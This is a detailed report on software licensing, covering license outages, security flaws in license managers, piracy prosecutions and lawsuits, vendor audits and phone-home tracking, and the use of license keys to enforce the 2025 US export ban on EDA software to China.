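People who ran MATLAB in a web browser could not use it until May 23. Jones reported in The Register that this mainly hurt schools and universities, which use the online version much more than companies do. It was exam season, and some students feared missing their deadlines.

How the outage affected people with MATLAB installed on their own computers depended largely on how the program checked its license. At the University of Pittsburgh, users couldn't sign in until the afternoon of May 21, according to Pitt IT's *Vendor Issue Affecting MATLAB Software* (2025). Two days later, MathWorks said that some people who hadn't signed in since October 2024 still couldn't.

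Customers with their own license servers could keep working. TU Dortmund, a German university, told its staff in *MathWorks, the manufacturer of MATLAB, has been hit by a ransomware attack* that they could still use MATLAB through its server, which requires no MathWorks account and sends the company no data. Jones also says some companies escaped the outage because they had their own servers. But those servers couldn't provide licenses that customers hadn't yet bought. An IT manager at an engineering firm told The Register that trouble buying new licenses "was really hampering our projects."

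Reports conflict about whether the outage affected copies of MATLAB that users had already installed and activated. *MATLAB Website Service Interruption Notice*, from the Taiwanese university NTHU, said it didn't. *Mathworks / Matlab ransomware May 2025* (2025), on the programming blog Scivision, said it affected users' ability to start MATLAB. Both could be right, because a copy that only reads a local license file doesn't need to contact MathWorks, while one that requires a sign-in does. Jones also mentions users who got MATLAB to open by first turning off their internet connection. That would make sense if the program used a stored license when offline but got stuck when it was online and couldn't find a working server.

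The University of Prince Edward Island told everyone, including people whose licenses worked, to stop using MathWorks software until the university could confirm that the software was safe to use (UPEI, *Security Notice*, 2025). UMass Lowell reset the passwords of people who had used MathWorks' systems because the attack might have reached the company's login systems, according to Fowles (2025).

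Some paying users said they had turned to pirated copies. Jones quotes a Reddit user who claimed to have a genuine license but to be running a pirated copy in a virtual machine to protect against malware. These anonymous posts don't show how many people did the same.

An outage like this can also leave customers without a valid license if theirs expires while it lasts. Suppose annual licenses expire evenly over the year and every customer renews on the last day. A ten-day outage would then affect 10/365 of them, or 2.7%. If the licenses last only 30 days, it would affect a third. Customers who renew at least ten days early would avoid the problem in both cases.

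### Mistakes by the issuer

An issuer can also cut off its own customers by accident. In June 2025, Autodesk removed a product key from its systems, and license checks began failing for some customers. According to Autodesk's *Revit Cloud Worksharing / Cloud Models* (2025), the failures logged them out of every Autodesk product on their machines. The problem lasted almost 36 hours, until Autodesk restored the key. The incident report's first notice came 32 hours after the problem began.

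For these customers, removing the key had the same effect as revoking their licenses. A vendor that can revoke a license within minutes can also cut off an honest customer by mistake. If the customer has a signed license file on its own server, a mistake at the vendor does no harm until the file expires. Such licenses are slow to revoke, but the delay gives the vendor time to notice and fix its errors.

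Autodesk has had shorter outages too. For a little over two hours on July 14, 2025, customers had trouble opening its products, according to a notice from Autodesk (2025). Two years earlier, users of AutoCAD versions 2016 to 2020 saw the message "Your AutoCAD license is not valid" for about an hour, according to IsDown's *Outage in Autodesk* (2023), which reproduces the company's notices.

Software vendors use Revenera's FlexNet Operations service to issue and manage licenses, so an outage there can affect the customers of many vendors at once. Pingoru's *Revenera incident* (2025) records a partial outage of just over four hours in October 2025. License servers on customers' premises can grant licenses without this service, so the outage should have affected only people who needed a new or changed license during those hours.

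Sometimes the issuer's systems work but the license they issue is wrong. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Autodesk software service disruption* (2020) reports that the university's renewed AutoCAD license covered only the latest version, while the university was running an older one. Maintenance on the vendor's servers delayed the replacement license, but the university installed it that afternoon.

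### When the customer's own server fails

On September 23, 2019, a license server failed at Cal Poly Humboldt, a university in California, leaving people unable to run 11 programs, including AutoCAD, MATLAB, SOLIDWORKS and Mathematica. The university had no workaround, but fixed the problem in about 20 minutes (Cal Poly Humboldt, 2019). Running many vendors' licenses on one server is convenient, but they can all fail together.

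Other repairs took much longer. Institute of Science Tokyo's *[Failure Report] 2024-07-04* (2024) describes a license server that stopped twice, leaving users of a supercomputer without MATLAB for 14 hours on a Thursday and then from that evening until Monday afternoon. The outages totaled about 106 hours, more than a year's downtime for a server that works 99% of the time. When the center published the report, it was still looking for the cause but had added a way to detect when the server was down. In January 2025, a license server fault at Lund University in Sweden caused MATLAB errors for more than two days, according to LUNARC's *MATLAB availability restored* (2025).

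The Ohio Supercomputer Center's unusually detailed log, *License Server Status*, lists 54 interruptions between July 2016 and July 2022. About two thirds lasted less than an hour, and most came from routine work such as installing a new license file or updating a server. Six lasted more than a day.

The longest outage occurred during a license renewal for STAR-CCM+, a program that simulates fluid flow. It began at midnight on November 27, 2017, and lasted three and a half days. The midnight start suggests that the old license had expired. The same thing nearly happened again in February 2026. In *Temporary StarCCM License Outage* (2026), OSC warned users that it had finished the renewal paperwork but was still waiting for the vendor to send the license file. Staff installed the new license about 30 hours before the old one ran out.

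### Network faults and faults on the user's machine

To a user, a broken network connection looks much like a failed server. Western Washington University had problems with its own services the day before it told users about the MathWorks outage, and staff explained in *RESOLVED* (2025) that the two were unrelated.

Error messages can also be misleading. Cyncly, which makes interior design software, warned its customers that a Revenera certificate update might stop them from logging in. A certificate is a signed file that lets a program check that it has reached the right server. Affected users would see an instruction to check their internet connection, but the fix was to install a new certificate on their computers, which could require an administrator's password.

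A mistake inside a program can stop every copy at once, while a fault on a user's machine normally stops only that person. DraftSight (2017) gave users 11 days' notice that a certificate problem would stop its drafting program from working on March 1, 2017, unless they installed a patch. The problem affected every supported Windows version released since 2012. The company didn't say whether the certificate was part of the licensing code, but an expired certificate there could have the same effect. Computers without an internet connection would presumably have stopped too, and someone would have had to carry the patch to each of them.

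### Why nobody knows how common outages are

There is no systematic count of license outages. Universities and public computing centers post notices because they have thousands of users to inform, but a chip designer whose license server fails has little reason to tell outsiders. Vendors' status pages cover the vendors' own online services, not the servers on their customers' premises. The public record therefore leaves out most firms that depend on floating licenses.

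A published notice may not show how long an outage lasted. On April 8, 2025, New Zealand's research computing service, NeSI, reported in *License Issues for University of Auckland ANSYS users* (2025) that people at the university couldn't check out Ansys licenses. It closed the notice on April 30 without giving a cause. Users may have gone three weeks without Ansys, or the outage may have ended within a day and the notice been left open. OSC's log is a better source for durations, but it covers only one site.

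### Security flaws in license managers

Licensing software can also give an attacker a way into the customer's network. A license server accepts requests from other machines, and licensing programs often run with high privileges, so a flaw in one may give an attacker control of the whole computer. Customers may not even know that they have the software, because it often comes inside another company's product. (Cracking is a separate problem, in which the attacker is usually the user.)

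Flaws in CodeMeter are the easiest to trace because industrial firms that build it into their products publish their own security notices, which give each flaw's severity on a scale from 0 to 10.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published an advisory on a group of CodeMeter flaws on September 8, 2020 (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020). According to CISA's *Wibu-Systems CodeMeter (Update F)*, an attacker could forge license files, stop other companies' programs that depend on CodeMeter, and possibly run code on the machine. CISA was still updating the advisory more than five months later.

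A flaw reported in August 2023 could let someone take over a CodeMeter license server through the network without logging in. BeyondMachines' *Wibu Systems license management critical but impacts multiple products* gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10. Another CodeMeter flaw, from 2025, could give someone already using a Windows computer more privileges than they should have. CISA's *Siemens Wibu CodeMeter Runtime* rates it 8.2.

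In August 2026, Wibu-Systems fixed five more flaws, with severity scores from 7.5 to 8.6. *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in CodeMeter Runtime van Wibu-Systems* (2026), an advisory from the Dutch cybersecurity agency NCSC-NL, says that attackers could crash the software, take control of its administration page or see license information from other users' sessions. One flaw affects only Windows and requires access to the computer. The others affect only machines set up as license servers, according to *WIBU CodeMeter Runtime* (2026), a notice from Vector, which makes tools for car electronics. Server mode is off by default, but customers who share floating licenses have to turn it on. Vector rated the risk as high, while the Dutch agency gave its advisory normal priority.

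Sentinel and FlexNet have had serious flaws too. In 2018, the security company Kaspersky reported 14 flaws in Sentinel's licensing software. A FlexNet flaw published in 2016 could let an attacker run code on a license server. Flaw counts can't show which product is safest, since researchers find more flaws in the software they examine most closely.

### How long patching takes

Wibu-Systems can fix CodeMeter, but each company that builds it into a product then has to test and release the new version, and each customer has to install it. This can take many months:

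| CodeMeter flaw | Product | Progress | Time since the flaw became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, score 9.8 | A Festo product | Fix planned for summer 2024 | About a year |
| May 2025, score 8.2 | Siemens Desigo CC V8.0 | Fix listed in January 2026 | 8 months |
| May 2025, score 8.2 | Siemens SENTRON Powermanager V8.0 | Fix listed in March 2026 | 10 months |

The Festo date comes from CISA's *FESTO Automation Suite, FluidDraw, and Festo Didactic Products* (2023), which reproduces a notice from Festo, a German maker of factory equipment. Other Festo products had a fix sooner. For the 2025 flaw, CERT-Bund's *Wibu-Systems CodeMeter* (2025) dates Wibu-Systems' notice to May 15, and a Siemens advisory (2025) records when the product fixes appeared. TRUMPF, which makes industrial lasers and machine tools, didn't publish a notice about what appears to be the same flaw until February 2026,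 according to CERT@VDE's *TRUMPF* (2026).

Customers can sometimes fix a flaw without waiting for the product maker. In August 2025, Siemens told users of the two products in the table that they could fix the flaw by installing a newer version of CodeMeter themselves. But in September, a separate notice from Siemens (2025) still listed no fix for other affected software.

The longest delay involved a flaw in curl, a free third-party program for transferring data that Wibu-Systems includes in CodeMeter. The flaw became public in 2023 and had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. More than two years later, CISA's *Siemens Desigo CC Product Family and SENTRON Powermanager* (2026) reported that several versions of these Siemens products, which manage buildings and electrical power, still contained it. A fix had to pass from curl to Wibu-Systems, then to Siemens, and finally to the people running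 the buildings.

Vector tells customers not to expose license servers to the internet and to let only trusted networks reach them. This makes an attack harder, but if the server has no internet connection at all, someone has to carry every security update to it by hand.

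## Cracked software, forged licenses and vendor audits

People who crack software want to run it without the vendor's permission, or to sell it to others who do. They have four main ways to do this:

- They can alter the program so that it runs without a valid license.
- They can forge a license that the program accepts as the vendor's own.
- They can write software that imitates a dongle.
- They can make one machine imitate another that has a genuine license.

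Synopsys accused InnoGrit, a chip company, of two of these. According to a U.S. District Court order, Synopsys alleged that InnoGrit had changed the identifying information on at least 15 computers in San Jose to get around the hostid check. It also alleged that an employee had downloaded counterfeit license keys from an Iranian website.

An altered program is the easiest to spread, because one person does the difficult work and everyone else just copies the result. Software that imitates a dongle can spread the same way, as can a forged license that works on any machine. If the program accepts only a license tied to the machine's hostid, each user needs a different forgery, but people can share a tool that produces them. License signatures guard only against forgery, and only while the vendor keeps its signing secrets secure.

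Imitating a licensed machine doesn't spread as well, because it requires a genuine license. The vendor can use the hostid in that license to trace the customer who bought it, and can refuse to renew the license.

### The Crack99 website

The best-documented seller of cracked engineering software is Xiang Li, who ran a website called Crack99 from Chengdu, China. *Chinese Citizen Sentenced To 12 Years In Prison For Cyber-Theft*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Delaware, reports that between April 2008 and June 2011 Li made over 700 sales to more than 400 customers in at least 28 US states and over 60 other countries.

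These numbers grew during the case. When Li pleaded guilty in January 2013, five months before the sentencing, prosecutors counted over 500 sales to at least 325 buyers, according to *Chinese Citizen Pleads Guilty To $100 Million Internet Software Piracy Conspiracy*, from the same office. They counted about 550 different titles from roughly 200 software makers.

Other people cracked the programs that Li sold. The U.S. *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2013) describes a supply chain that began with genuine copies. Some were free trials, and others came from dishonest distributors or employees. Loosely organized groups, mostly in China and Russia, removed the license controls and posted the cracked copies on forums. Middlemen like Li then sold the software and helped customers install it.

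Customers paid in large part for the help. Li and the customers exchanged over 25,000 emails about pirated software, and prosecutors said that many of these programs wouldn't have worked without such guidance. Duplicating a cracked copy costs nothing, but a complicated engineering program can still be hard to get running.

Customers also got no updates, so anyone who wanted a newer version needed a new crack. They might not have had to wait long, since Li was selling a cracked version of Satellite Tool Kit, a program for simulating space and battlefield missions, within weeks of its release.

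One of the biggest customers was Wronald Best, chief scientist at MPD, a Kentucky company that made components for the US military. *Chief Scientist Of Government Contractor Sentenced To One Year In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Delaware, reports that Best paid over $6,000 for more than 60 cracked programs from Li and other sources. He used them to design parts for Black Hawk helicopters, Patriot missiles and the president's helicopter fleet. He also used his position to get trial licenses from software companies, which he passed on to the crackers.

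Software makers had sent Li legal notices demanding that he stop. Li told undercover agents that he ignored the notices and deleted them. The agents had spent more than a year buying software from the site, and persuaded Li to deliver an order in person on Saipan, a Pacific island that is US territory. They arrested him there on June 7, 2011.

Under the *Memorandum of Plea Agreement* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Delaware, 2013), Li pleaded guilty to one count each of conspiracy to commit copyright infringement and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He gave up six website addresses, and prosecutors agreed to drop the other 44 charges. They sought a sentence of 17 and a half years, and the judge imposed 12.

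### Where the $100 million figure comes from

Official accounts of the case value the software at over $100 million. Prosecutors got this figure by asking the manufacturers for their retail prices and multiplying each price by the number of copies. They stopped counting once the total passed $100 million, after 144 of the 700 sales and most of the programs that Li delivered on Saipan. One product accounts for 78% of it:

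| Software | Copies | Retail price per copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catia | 21 | $3,812,242 | $80.1 million |
| Agilent ADS | 15 | $823,022 | $12.3 million |
| Siemens NX | 25 | $250,000 | $6.3 million |
| All others | 96 | Various | $3.7 million |

Catia is a design program for cars and aircraft. A price of $3.8 million per copy presumably includes every add-on module, and few customers would buy them all.

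Li charged agents $1,000 for a copy of Satellite Tool Kit worth over $150,000, and $200 for a $50,000 program that analyzes aircraft structures. Prosecutors could confirm only a little over $60,000 in total proceeds, though they had no data from payment companies outside the United States.

Li's lawyers wanted the judge to base the sentence on what Li had earned. Prosecutors replied that if someone stole the Hope Diamond and sold it for $25, nobody would call it a $25 theft. Federal sentencing guidelines supported the prosecution, because they use the genuine product's retail price when the copy is a digital reproduction.

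The retail price may be a reasonable measure of how serious the crime was, but it doesn't show what the software makers lost. A software maker loses money on a cracked copy only if the buyer would otherwise have paid for a license. One of Li's customers, in Syria, had asked a US company for a quote on a chip-design program worth about $24,000. The company refused because US law prohibited the sale, and the customer then paid Li $185. The company lost no revenue from Li's sale, since it couldn't legally have sold to that customer.

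Even so, an official quoted in ICE's *Chinese national sentenced to 12 years in prison for cyber theft* described the $100 million as "lost revenue to American companies." (ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, investigated the case.) Nobody knows how many of the 144 sales replaced a full-price purchase, but if one in a hundred had, the loss would have been about $1 million.

National piracy estimates have the same problem. Prosecutors cited a study by the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, which valued China's illegal software market in 2011 at $9 billion and put the piracy rate at 77%. The group's members benefit from tougher enforcement, so they have an interest in high estimates. The dollar figure is also based on market prices, which many users of pirated copies would never have paid.

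### A bypassed dongle in MGE v. GE

A software maker can prove that someone used a cracked program and still recover nothing. MGE UPS Systems made backup power supplies. Technicians serviced some models with MGE software that ran only with a dongle attached to the laptop. Each dongle had an expiration date and a maximum number of uses.

Sometime before June 2000, employees of the service company PMI got hold of a copy that no longer needed the dongle. GE bought PMI in 2001, and MGE sued in 2004. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided the case in *MGE UPS Systems Inc v. GE Consumer and Industrial Inc* (Garza, 2010).

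GE admitted to five uses of MGE's software and that a laptop it recovered from a former PMI employee held a cracked copy. MGE alleged 428 uses, some of them after a judge had ordered GE to stop. Two witnesses at the trial admitted to using MGE's software or trade secrets, but nobody found their laptops.

MGE asked for over $100 million, and the jury awarded $4.6 million. The appeals court reduced the award to zero because MGE hadn't shown how much GE had earned from the infringement. The trial judge had thrown out the testimony of MGE's only damages expert. The remaining evidence was a chart of PMI's total revenue, but only about 10% of PMI's power-supply servicing involved MGE machines. The appeals court kept the order banning GE from using the software.

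The court also rejected MGE's claim that GE had broken the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing access controls. MGE had no evidence that anyone at GE or PMI had altered the software, only that people there had used it afterward. The court held that using a program someone else has already cracked may infringe copyright but doesn't count as bypassing the control.

By this reasoning, which laws a user has broken depends on how the software was cracked. Someone who runs an altered program may never have bypassed anything, while someone who uses a forged license arguably bypasses the license check each time. In *Synopsys v. AzurEngine*, a California case about counterfeit keys, Judge Burns found it irrelevant that AzurEngine believed it had a valid license through a Chinese business partner. Even a genuine license wouldn't have allowed it to use counterfeit keys.

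### Counterfeit keys in Synopsys v. Ubiquiti

Synopsys made a similar accusation against Ubiquiti, a San Jose maker of networking equipment. The allegations appear in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc.*, an August 2017 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In late 2013, a Ubiquiti project lead told Synopsys that Ubiquiti was interested in 21 licenses for Synopsys's chip-design software. Synopsys gave Ubiquiti a 90-day evaluation license for one program, on two computers in San Jose.

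The following spring, Synopsys also gave temporary keys to a Ubiquiti subsidiary in Taiwan. The keys allowed one or two copies to run at once on specific machines and expired in two to four weeks. Synopsys alleged that employees there began using counterfeit keys within days, even though they had valid ones. It counted at least 39,000 uses of counterfeit keys in all, linked to at least 15 names.

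Synopsys said that it discovered this in March 2016, that it told Ubiquiti to stop in May, and that the use continued. It sued in February 2017. The judge let most of the claims go ahead, including those for bypassing access controls.

Synopsys then accused Ubiquiti of destroying tens of thousands of relevant files, and Ubiquiti replied that the destruction was unintentional, according to Law360's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al* (2018).

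The case ended in January 2019 without a trial. In *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed all claims at the parties' joint request and entered a judgment and permanent injunction that the companies had agreed to. Each side paid its own costs. The order doesn't mention any other payment, so the public can't tell whether Ubiquiti paid Synopsys or how much.

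### How an audit works

Most license disputes never reach a court. A vendor's contract usually lets it audit customers to check that their use matches what they have paid for. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Yunjing Intelligent Innovation (Shenzhen) Co., Ltd* (2026) includes the license terms of Cadence, another large EDA company. Customers must keep full and accurate records of their use and have a reasonable way to stop unlicensed people from using the software. Cadence may audit the records, and the customer must correct any problems and pay any shortfall in fees.

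The license server's log is an obvious place to start. A FlexNet vendor daemon can record each checkout, check-in and refusal in a text file. At Acme's customer, part of one morning might look like this:

```
10:42:17 (acmed) OUT: "layout" priya@ws14
11:03:51 (acmed) DENIED: "layout" tom@ws22
12:05:40 (acmed) IN: "layout" priya@ws14
```

The log shows that Priya used the layout tool for about 83 minutes on the machine ws14, and that Tom asked for a license and didn't get one. An auditor can use the log to check where people use the software and to look for contractors who have no right to it. The log is less useful for finding too many copies running at once, because the server refuses requests over the limit.

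The log also misses most cracked copies. An altered program may never ask the server for a license, and someone with forged licenses can run them on a separate server that the auditor doesn't know about. Since the log is ordinary text, the customer could also edit it. Vendors therefore use other evidence too:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| License server log | Who used genuine licenses, and on which machines | Copies that don't use that server |
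| Automatic reports to the vendor | Unlicensed copies on connected machines | Machines with no internet connection |
| Tips from employees | Unlicensed use on any machine | Anything nobody reports |
| Copies of a suspect's disks | Cracked programs and forged licenses | Lost machines and erased files |

Siemens collects tips through an anonymous online form. Its page, *Reporting piracy*, warns that companies using unlicensed software may face civil and criminal penalties.

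A vendor needs a court order to copy a customer's disks against the customer's wishes. Synopsys asked for forensic copies of devices that had used its software with counterfeit keys in a *Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* against the University of Rhode Island. The company had already identified the user names and network addresses involved.

### Software that reports unlicensed use

Automatic reports can give a vendor that kind of detail without the customer's help. The vendor's program includes code that checks for signs of tampering and, if it finds them, sends information over the internet. Cadence calls its version the Phone Home System.

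In *Cadence v. Yunjing*, this system recorded over 200,000 unauthorized uses by a Chinese group that sells robot vacuum cleaners under the name Narwal. The reports ran from January 2022 to July 2025 and included at least 80 user names with company email addresses. Cadence wrote to Narwal about the findings and asked for an audit, then sued when Narwal didn't agree to one.

The problem sounds bigger when measured in uses than in users. Spread evenly over 80 users, 200,000 uses comes to 2,500 each, or about three per working day, which is roughly what one would expect from engineers who open a program a few times a day.

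Converting either number into a license fee is also hard, because the price of floating licenses depends on how many copies run at once. Suppose each of the 80 people used the same program a tenth of the time. On average, eight copies would be running, and by the Erlang formula, 13 floating licenses would keep refused requests to about 3%. A vendor could therefore argue that Narwal should pay for 80 licenses when Narwal could argue that it needed only 13.

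Companies that sell detection tools have an interest in high counts, since software makers buy the tools to find unpaid use. But a software maker that goes to court may have to hand over the records behind its total. Cadence gave Narwal spreadsheets of the Phone Home data, which Narwal can check against its own staff lists and machines. Outsiders can't check an industry-wide piracy estimate this way.

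### Customers' objections

Synopsys also found the alleged use at Ubiquiti through reporting software, which Synopsys called "piracy tracking" and Ubiquiti called "spyware." Ubiquiti and its subsidiary responded with their own claims, which Orrick (2018) describes in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al*.

They said the hidden code had collected user names, email addresses, network addresses and system logs, some of it from parts of their computers unrelated to Synopsys. They said it had then shared this information with SmartFlow, which supplied the tracking software, and with a related company, ITCA. Ubiquiti argued that this broke the confidentiality agreement it had signed with Synopsys before the evaluation.

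Ubiquiti first learned of the tracking in May 2016, when ITCA emailed Ubiquiti's chief executive on Synopsys' behalf to demand payment. Ubiquiti called the fees "exorbitant" and said tracking software often identified the wrong people. It also alleged that Synopsys had known about the use for two and a half years and kept quiet so that the bill would grow. Synopsys said it discovered the use in March 2016.

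Synopsys replied that Ubiquiti had agreed to the tracking. Anyone who downloaded the software had to click through a notice about piracy detection, which also said that Synopsys uses the information to pursue infringers. Ubiquiti disputed whether anyone there had clicked to accept.

The judge dismissed the subsidiary's claims, mainly because it hadn't shown any real harm, but allowed it to try again. Its computers still worked, and the information Synopsys collected had no obvious economic value. The cost of investigating didn't count as harm either, because the companies would have had to investigate the piracy accusation anyway.

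The judge was more sympathetic on privacy, however, and didn't accept that voluntarily installing a program gives its maker permission for everything hidden inside it. If tracking software secretly searches unrelated parts of a customer's system, the customer could have a valid claim if it can also prove harm. The parties settled before any court decided whether Synopsys' software had done this.

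An audit takes up staff time, which gives even honest customers another reason to object. Vendors can reduce this burden by asking only for records relevant to the license, though they have less reason to limit their requests when a customer has already refused to cooperate.

### Who an audit can reach

An audit clause seems useless against someone who never signed a contract. Narwal said it wasn't a Cadence customer, had policies against unlicensed software, and hadn't accepted any terms. Its employees had downloaded a cracked copy whose installer clicked "I accept" automatically.

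In March 2026 the judge ruled that this could still count as accepting the contract, because the employees had chosen to use that installer. Narwal had also advertised for engineers who knew Cadence's software, which suggested that the company knew its staff were using it. In a similar case in 2021, though, a Pennsylvania court found no contract because the user hadn't paid for a license.

Narwal also argued that a California court had no power over Chinese companies with no staff or equipment in the United States. The judge disagreed, partly because Cadence creates its license files in San Jose and Narwal allegedly used counterfeit ones to get around that system. The ruling came 11 months after Narwal asked the court to dismiss the case, and it only lets the case continue, so Cadence still has to prove its claims.

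If Cadence wins, it will also have to collect what the court awards. Narwal advertises its products in the United States, so it has some reason to obey an American court, but a company that does no business there would have much less.

Li ignored software makers' demands for years, and US agents could arrest him only after he traveled to US territory. Ubiquiti was easier to reach because its headquarters were a short drive from Synopsys. In *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California even refused to rule out searching computers in Taiwan for evidence.

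The vendor has to know whom to accuse before any of this can happen. Cadence identified Narwal from email addresses that the cracked software sent over the internet. But Narwal told the court that people can install and use the software without a connection. In that case the vendor gets no report and depends on an employee who informs it, or on evidence such as a job advertisement. Even when the vendor knows who the customer is, it can force an audit only if the customer has people, property or business within reach of a court that will act.

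## License keys as a tool of export control

A vendor may be unable to audit a customer in another country, but it doesn't need a court to refuse that customer's next license key. A government can also order the vendor to refuse, because the vendor is usually under its jurisdiction even when the customer isn't.

An export license is a government's permission to ship or transfer a controlled item, whereas a license key is the vendor's signed data that unlocks a program. When the government refuses an export license, the vendor has to withhold the key. Keys the vendor has already issued keep working until they expire, so the effect of a ban depends on the expiry dates the vendor set.

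### The 2025 ban on EDA sales to China

On May 23, 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, sent Cadence a letter. It required the company to get an export license before supplying EDA software or technology to anyone in China, or to Chinese military users anywhere, according to a company filing quoted by TipRanks. Siemens received a letter of the same date. Synopsys (2025) received one on May 29, the day after reporting its quarterly results.

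BIS had normally used such letters to restrict sales to particular buyers. *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, an alert from the US law firm Kirkland & Ellis, calls naming a whole country a novel step. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as a response to China's delays in approving rare earth exports.

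The vendors quickly cut off what they supplied online. By May 29, an employee of a Chinese chip company could no longer download Cadence's software or Calibre, Siemens' program for checking chip layouts, according to Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025). Synopsys' software was still available that day. On May 30, Synopsys told its staff in China that it was blocking sales and halting new orders, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025). It also disabled Chinese customers' access to its support website, according to RTHK's *Chip design firm Synopsys forced to stop Chinese sales* (2025).

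Kirkland & Ellis says the letters prohibited updates and patches but didn't affect software already installed on customers' premises in China. A chip designer with a valid key could therefore keep working but couldn't get bug fixes.

### When Synopsys' customers would have lost access

Trey Campbell, Synopsys' head of investor relations, explained the timing to investors on June 4 (*Synopsys at Bank of America Conference*, 2025). Synopsys' EDA contracts typically run for two and a half to three and a half years, but the company issues keys for only one year at a time. If the ban had lasted, every customer would have "gone dark" within about a year, on a date that depended on its renewal.

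Press reports differ on whether customers would eventually have lost access to the tools. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), citing the Chinese website Mydrivers, says that customers could keep using the tools after their contracts ended, but without updates. Wang's *China delays Synopsys–Ansys deal amid heightened US tech export curbs* says that customers would lose access after a delay that depended on the length of their contracts.

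In the transcript, Campbell did say that customers could keep using the tools without fixes, but was apparently talking about the time before their keys expired. Mydrivers seems to have applied the remark to the time after the contract ended, which would explain the conflict. Campbell gave no such cutoff for Synopsys' hardware or for ready-made chip designs that customers had already downloaded, which may have added to the confusion.

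For the software, then, the yearly key sets the limit. A customer two months into a three-year contract had ten months left, not 34.

BIS withdrew the restrictions on July 2, which was 40 days after the first letters. If a vendor's yearly keys expire evenly over the year, 11% of them (40/365) would have expired in that time. For Synopsys, whose letter came six days later, the share is 9% (34/365).

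Even these figures overstate the disruption, because a key that expired on June 30 was out of use for only two days. On an average day of the ban, about 5.5% of yearly keys would have been out of use. Other key lengths would have given very different results:

| Length of each key | Expired by the end of a 40-day ban | Expired on an average day of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 100% | 91% |
| 30 days | 100% | 63% |
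| 90 days | 44% | 22% |
| 1 year | 11% | 5.5% |
| 3 years | 4% | 2% |

For a six-week ban to stop most customers from using the software, a vendor would need to issue keys that last about a month. Such short keys would also leave those customers more exposed to outages like the one at MathWorks.

The assumption that expiry dates are spread evenly is weak, because software companies often sign contracts at the end of a financial quarter. Synopsys' quarter had ended on April 30 and the next would end around July 31, so the ban fell between two busy dates, and well under 9% of its keys may have expired during it. A vendor whose quarter ended on June 30 could have had many more expire.

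### How the ban ended

The government normally gives vendors four to twelve weeks to comment on new restrictions, Campbell said. This time it gave them none, so Synopsys stopped all shipments to China and then asked BIS what it could still sell. One open question was whether the ban covered Chinese employees of American companies.

According to TrendForce, Synopsys had resumed some sales of hardware and ready-made designs by mid-June and partly reopened its support website, but the main EDA tools remained off-limits. Tom's Hardware reported in *Vital chipmaking software access restored to China* that engineers at several Chinese companies could log in to Synopsys' and Cadence's support sites again soon after Presidents Trump and Xi spoke on June 5, but cautioned that the timing may be a coincidence.

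Synopsys (2025) said on July 2 that it was working to restore access to the restricted products. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) says that Siemens had restored access by the next day. Yicai Global's *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs* reports that the change covered only tools for older chips, with features of 28 nanometers (nm) and above. None of the three vendors' statements mentions such a limit.

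Most keys hadn't expired, so nearly all the pressure on customers in those weeks must have come from losing downloads, fixes and support, and from not knowing how long the ban would last.

Synopsys can also block one use of a program without stopping the rest. Since 2022, the United States has controlled exports of software for designing chips with "gate-all-around" transistors, the type used in the most advanced chips. Campbell said Synopsys still sells Fusion Compiler, one of its main design tools, in China, but that it doesn't work there for gate-all-around designs. The tool contacts Synopsys, which can control what the tool permits, so this method works only on connected machines.

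### Software downloaded without keys

Three companies that Cadence had stopped dealing with were nevertheless able to download its software for months or years. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025) describes what happened, and Cadence admitted to the conduct. All three were on the Entity List, a US blacklist of organizations that can't receive controlled items without an export license. Cadence had procedures for cutting off such customers, but gaps in its systems left the downloads open:

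| Company | Period of the downloads | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Mikron, a Russian chip maker | October 2016 to August 2018 | 22 months |
| Huawei | May 2019 to April 2021 | 22 months |
| SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer | April to December 2021 | 8 months |

Cadence's download system failed, but the companies didn't receive the keys for "the majority" of this software. Because Cadence controlled downloads and keys separately, one mistake didn't give the companies everything they needed.

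The order doesn't specify how much software fell outside the majority, or whether the companies used any of it. Some of it may have worked with older keys that hadn't expired. The companies could also have used forged keys or cracked copies of the downloads. Withholding a key therefore stops only customers who can't get around the license check.

It also didn't protect Cadence legally, because BIS treated the downloads themselves as illegal exports, whether or not the companies could run what they had downloaded.

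### A military university under another name

Most of the order concerns a customer that Cadence supplied willingly. BIS added China's National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List in February 2015 because the university used American components in supercomputers that the US government believed supported nuclear weapons work. Over the next five years, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary made 56 sales and loans worth $45.3 million to "Central South CAD Center," an alias for the university.

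Staff in China had many reasons to suspect this. The customer's address, 54 Beiya Road, didn't exist, but 54 Deya Road was on the university's campus. In 2015, an employee warned colleagues by email to be careful about which name they used, since the subject was "too sensitive." In 2020, engineers working for the subsidiary supervised an installation at the university's north gate.

License keys offered no protection here, because Cadence had approved the customer. A signature can prove that the vendor agreed to supply Central South CAD Center, but not who that customer really is. The software also could not have reported its location over the internet. One technician said the site had no email or internet access because it was "military related with very strict rules."

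Keys for EDA programs could have controlled only a small part of these exports anyway. Hardware made up about 70% of their value, chip designs 24%, and software that Cadence sold separately 6%.

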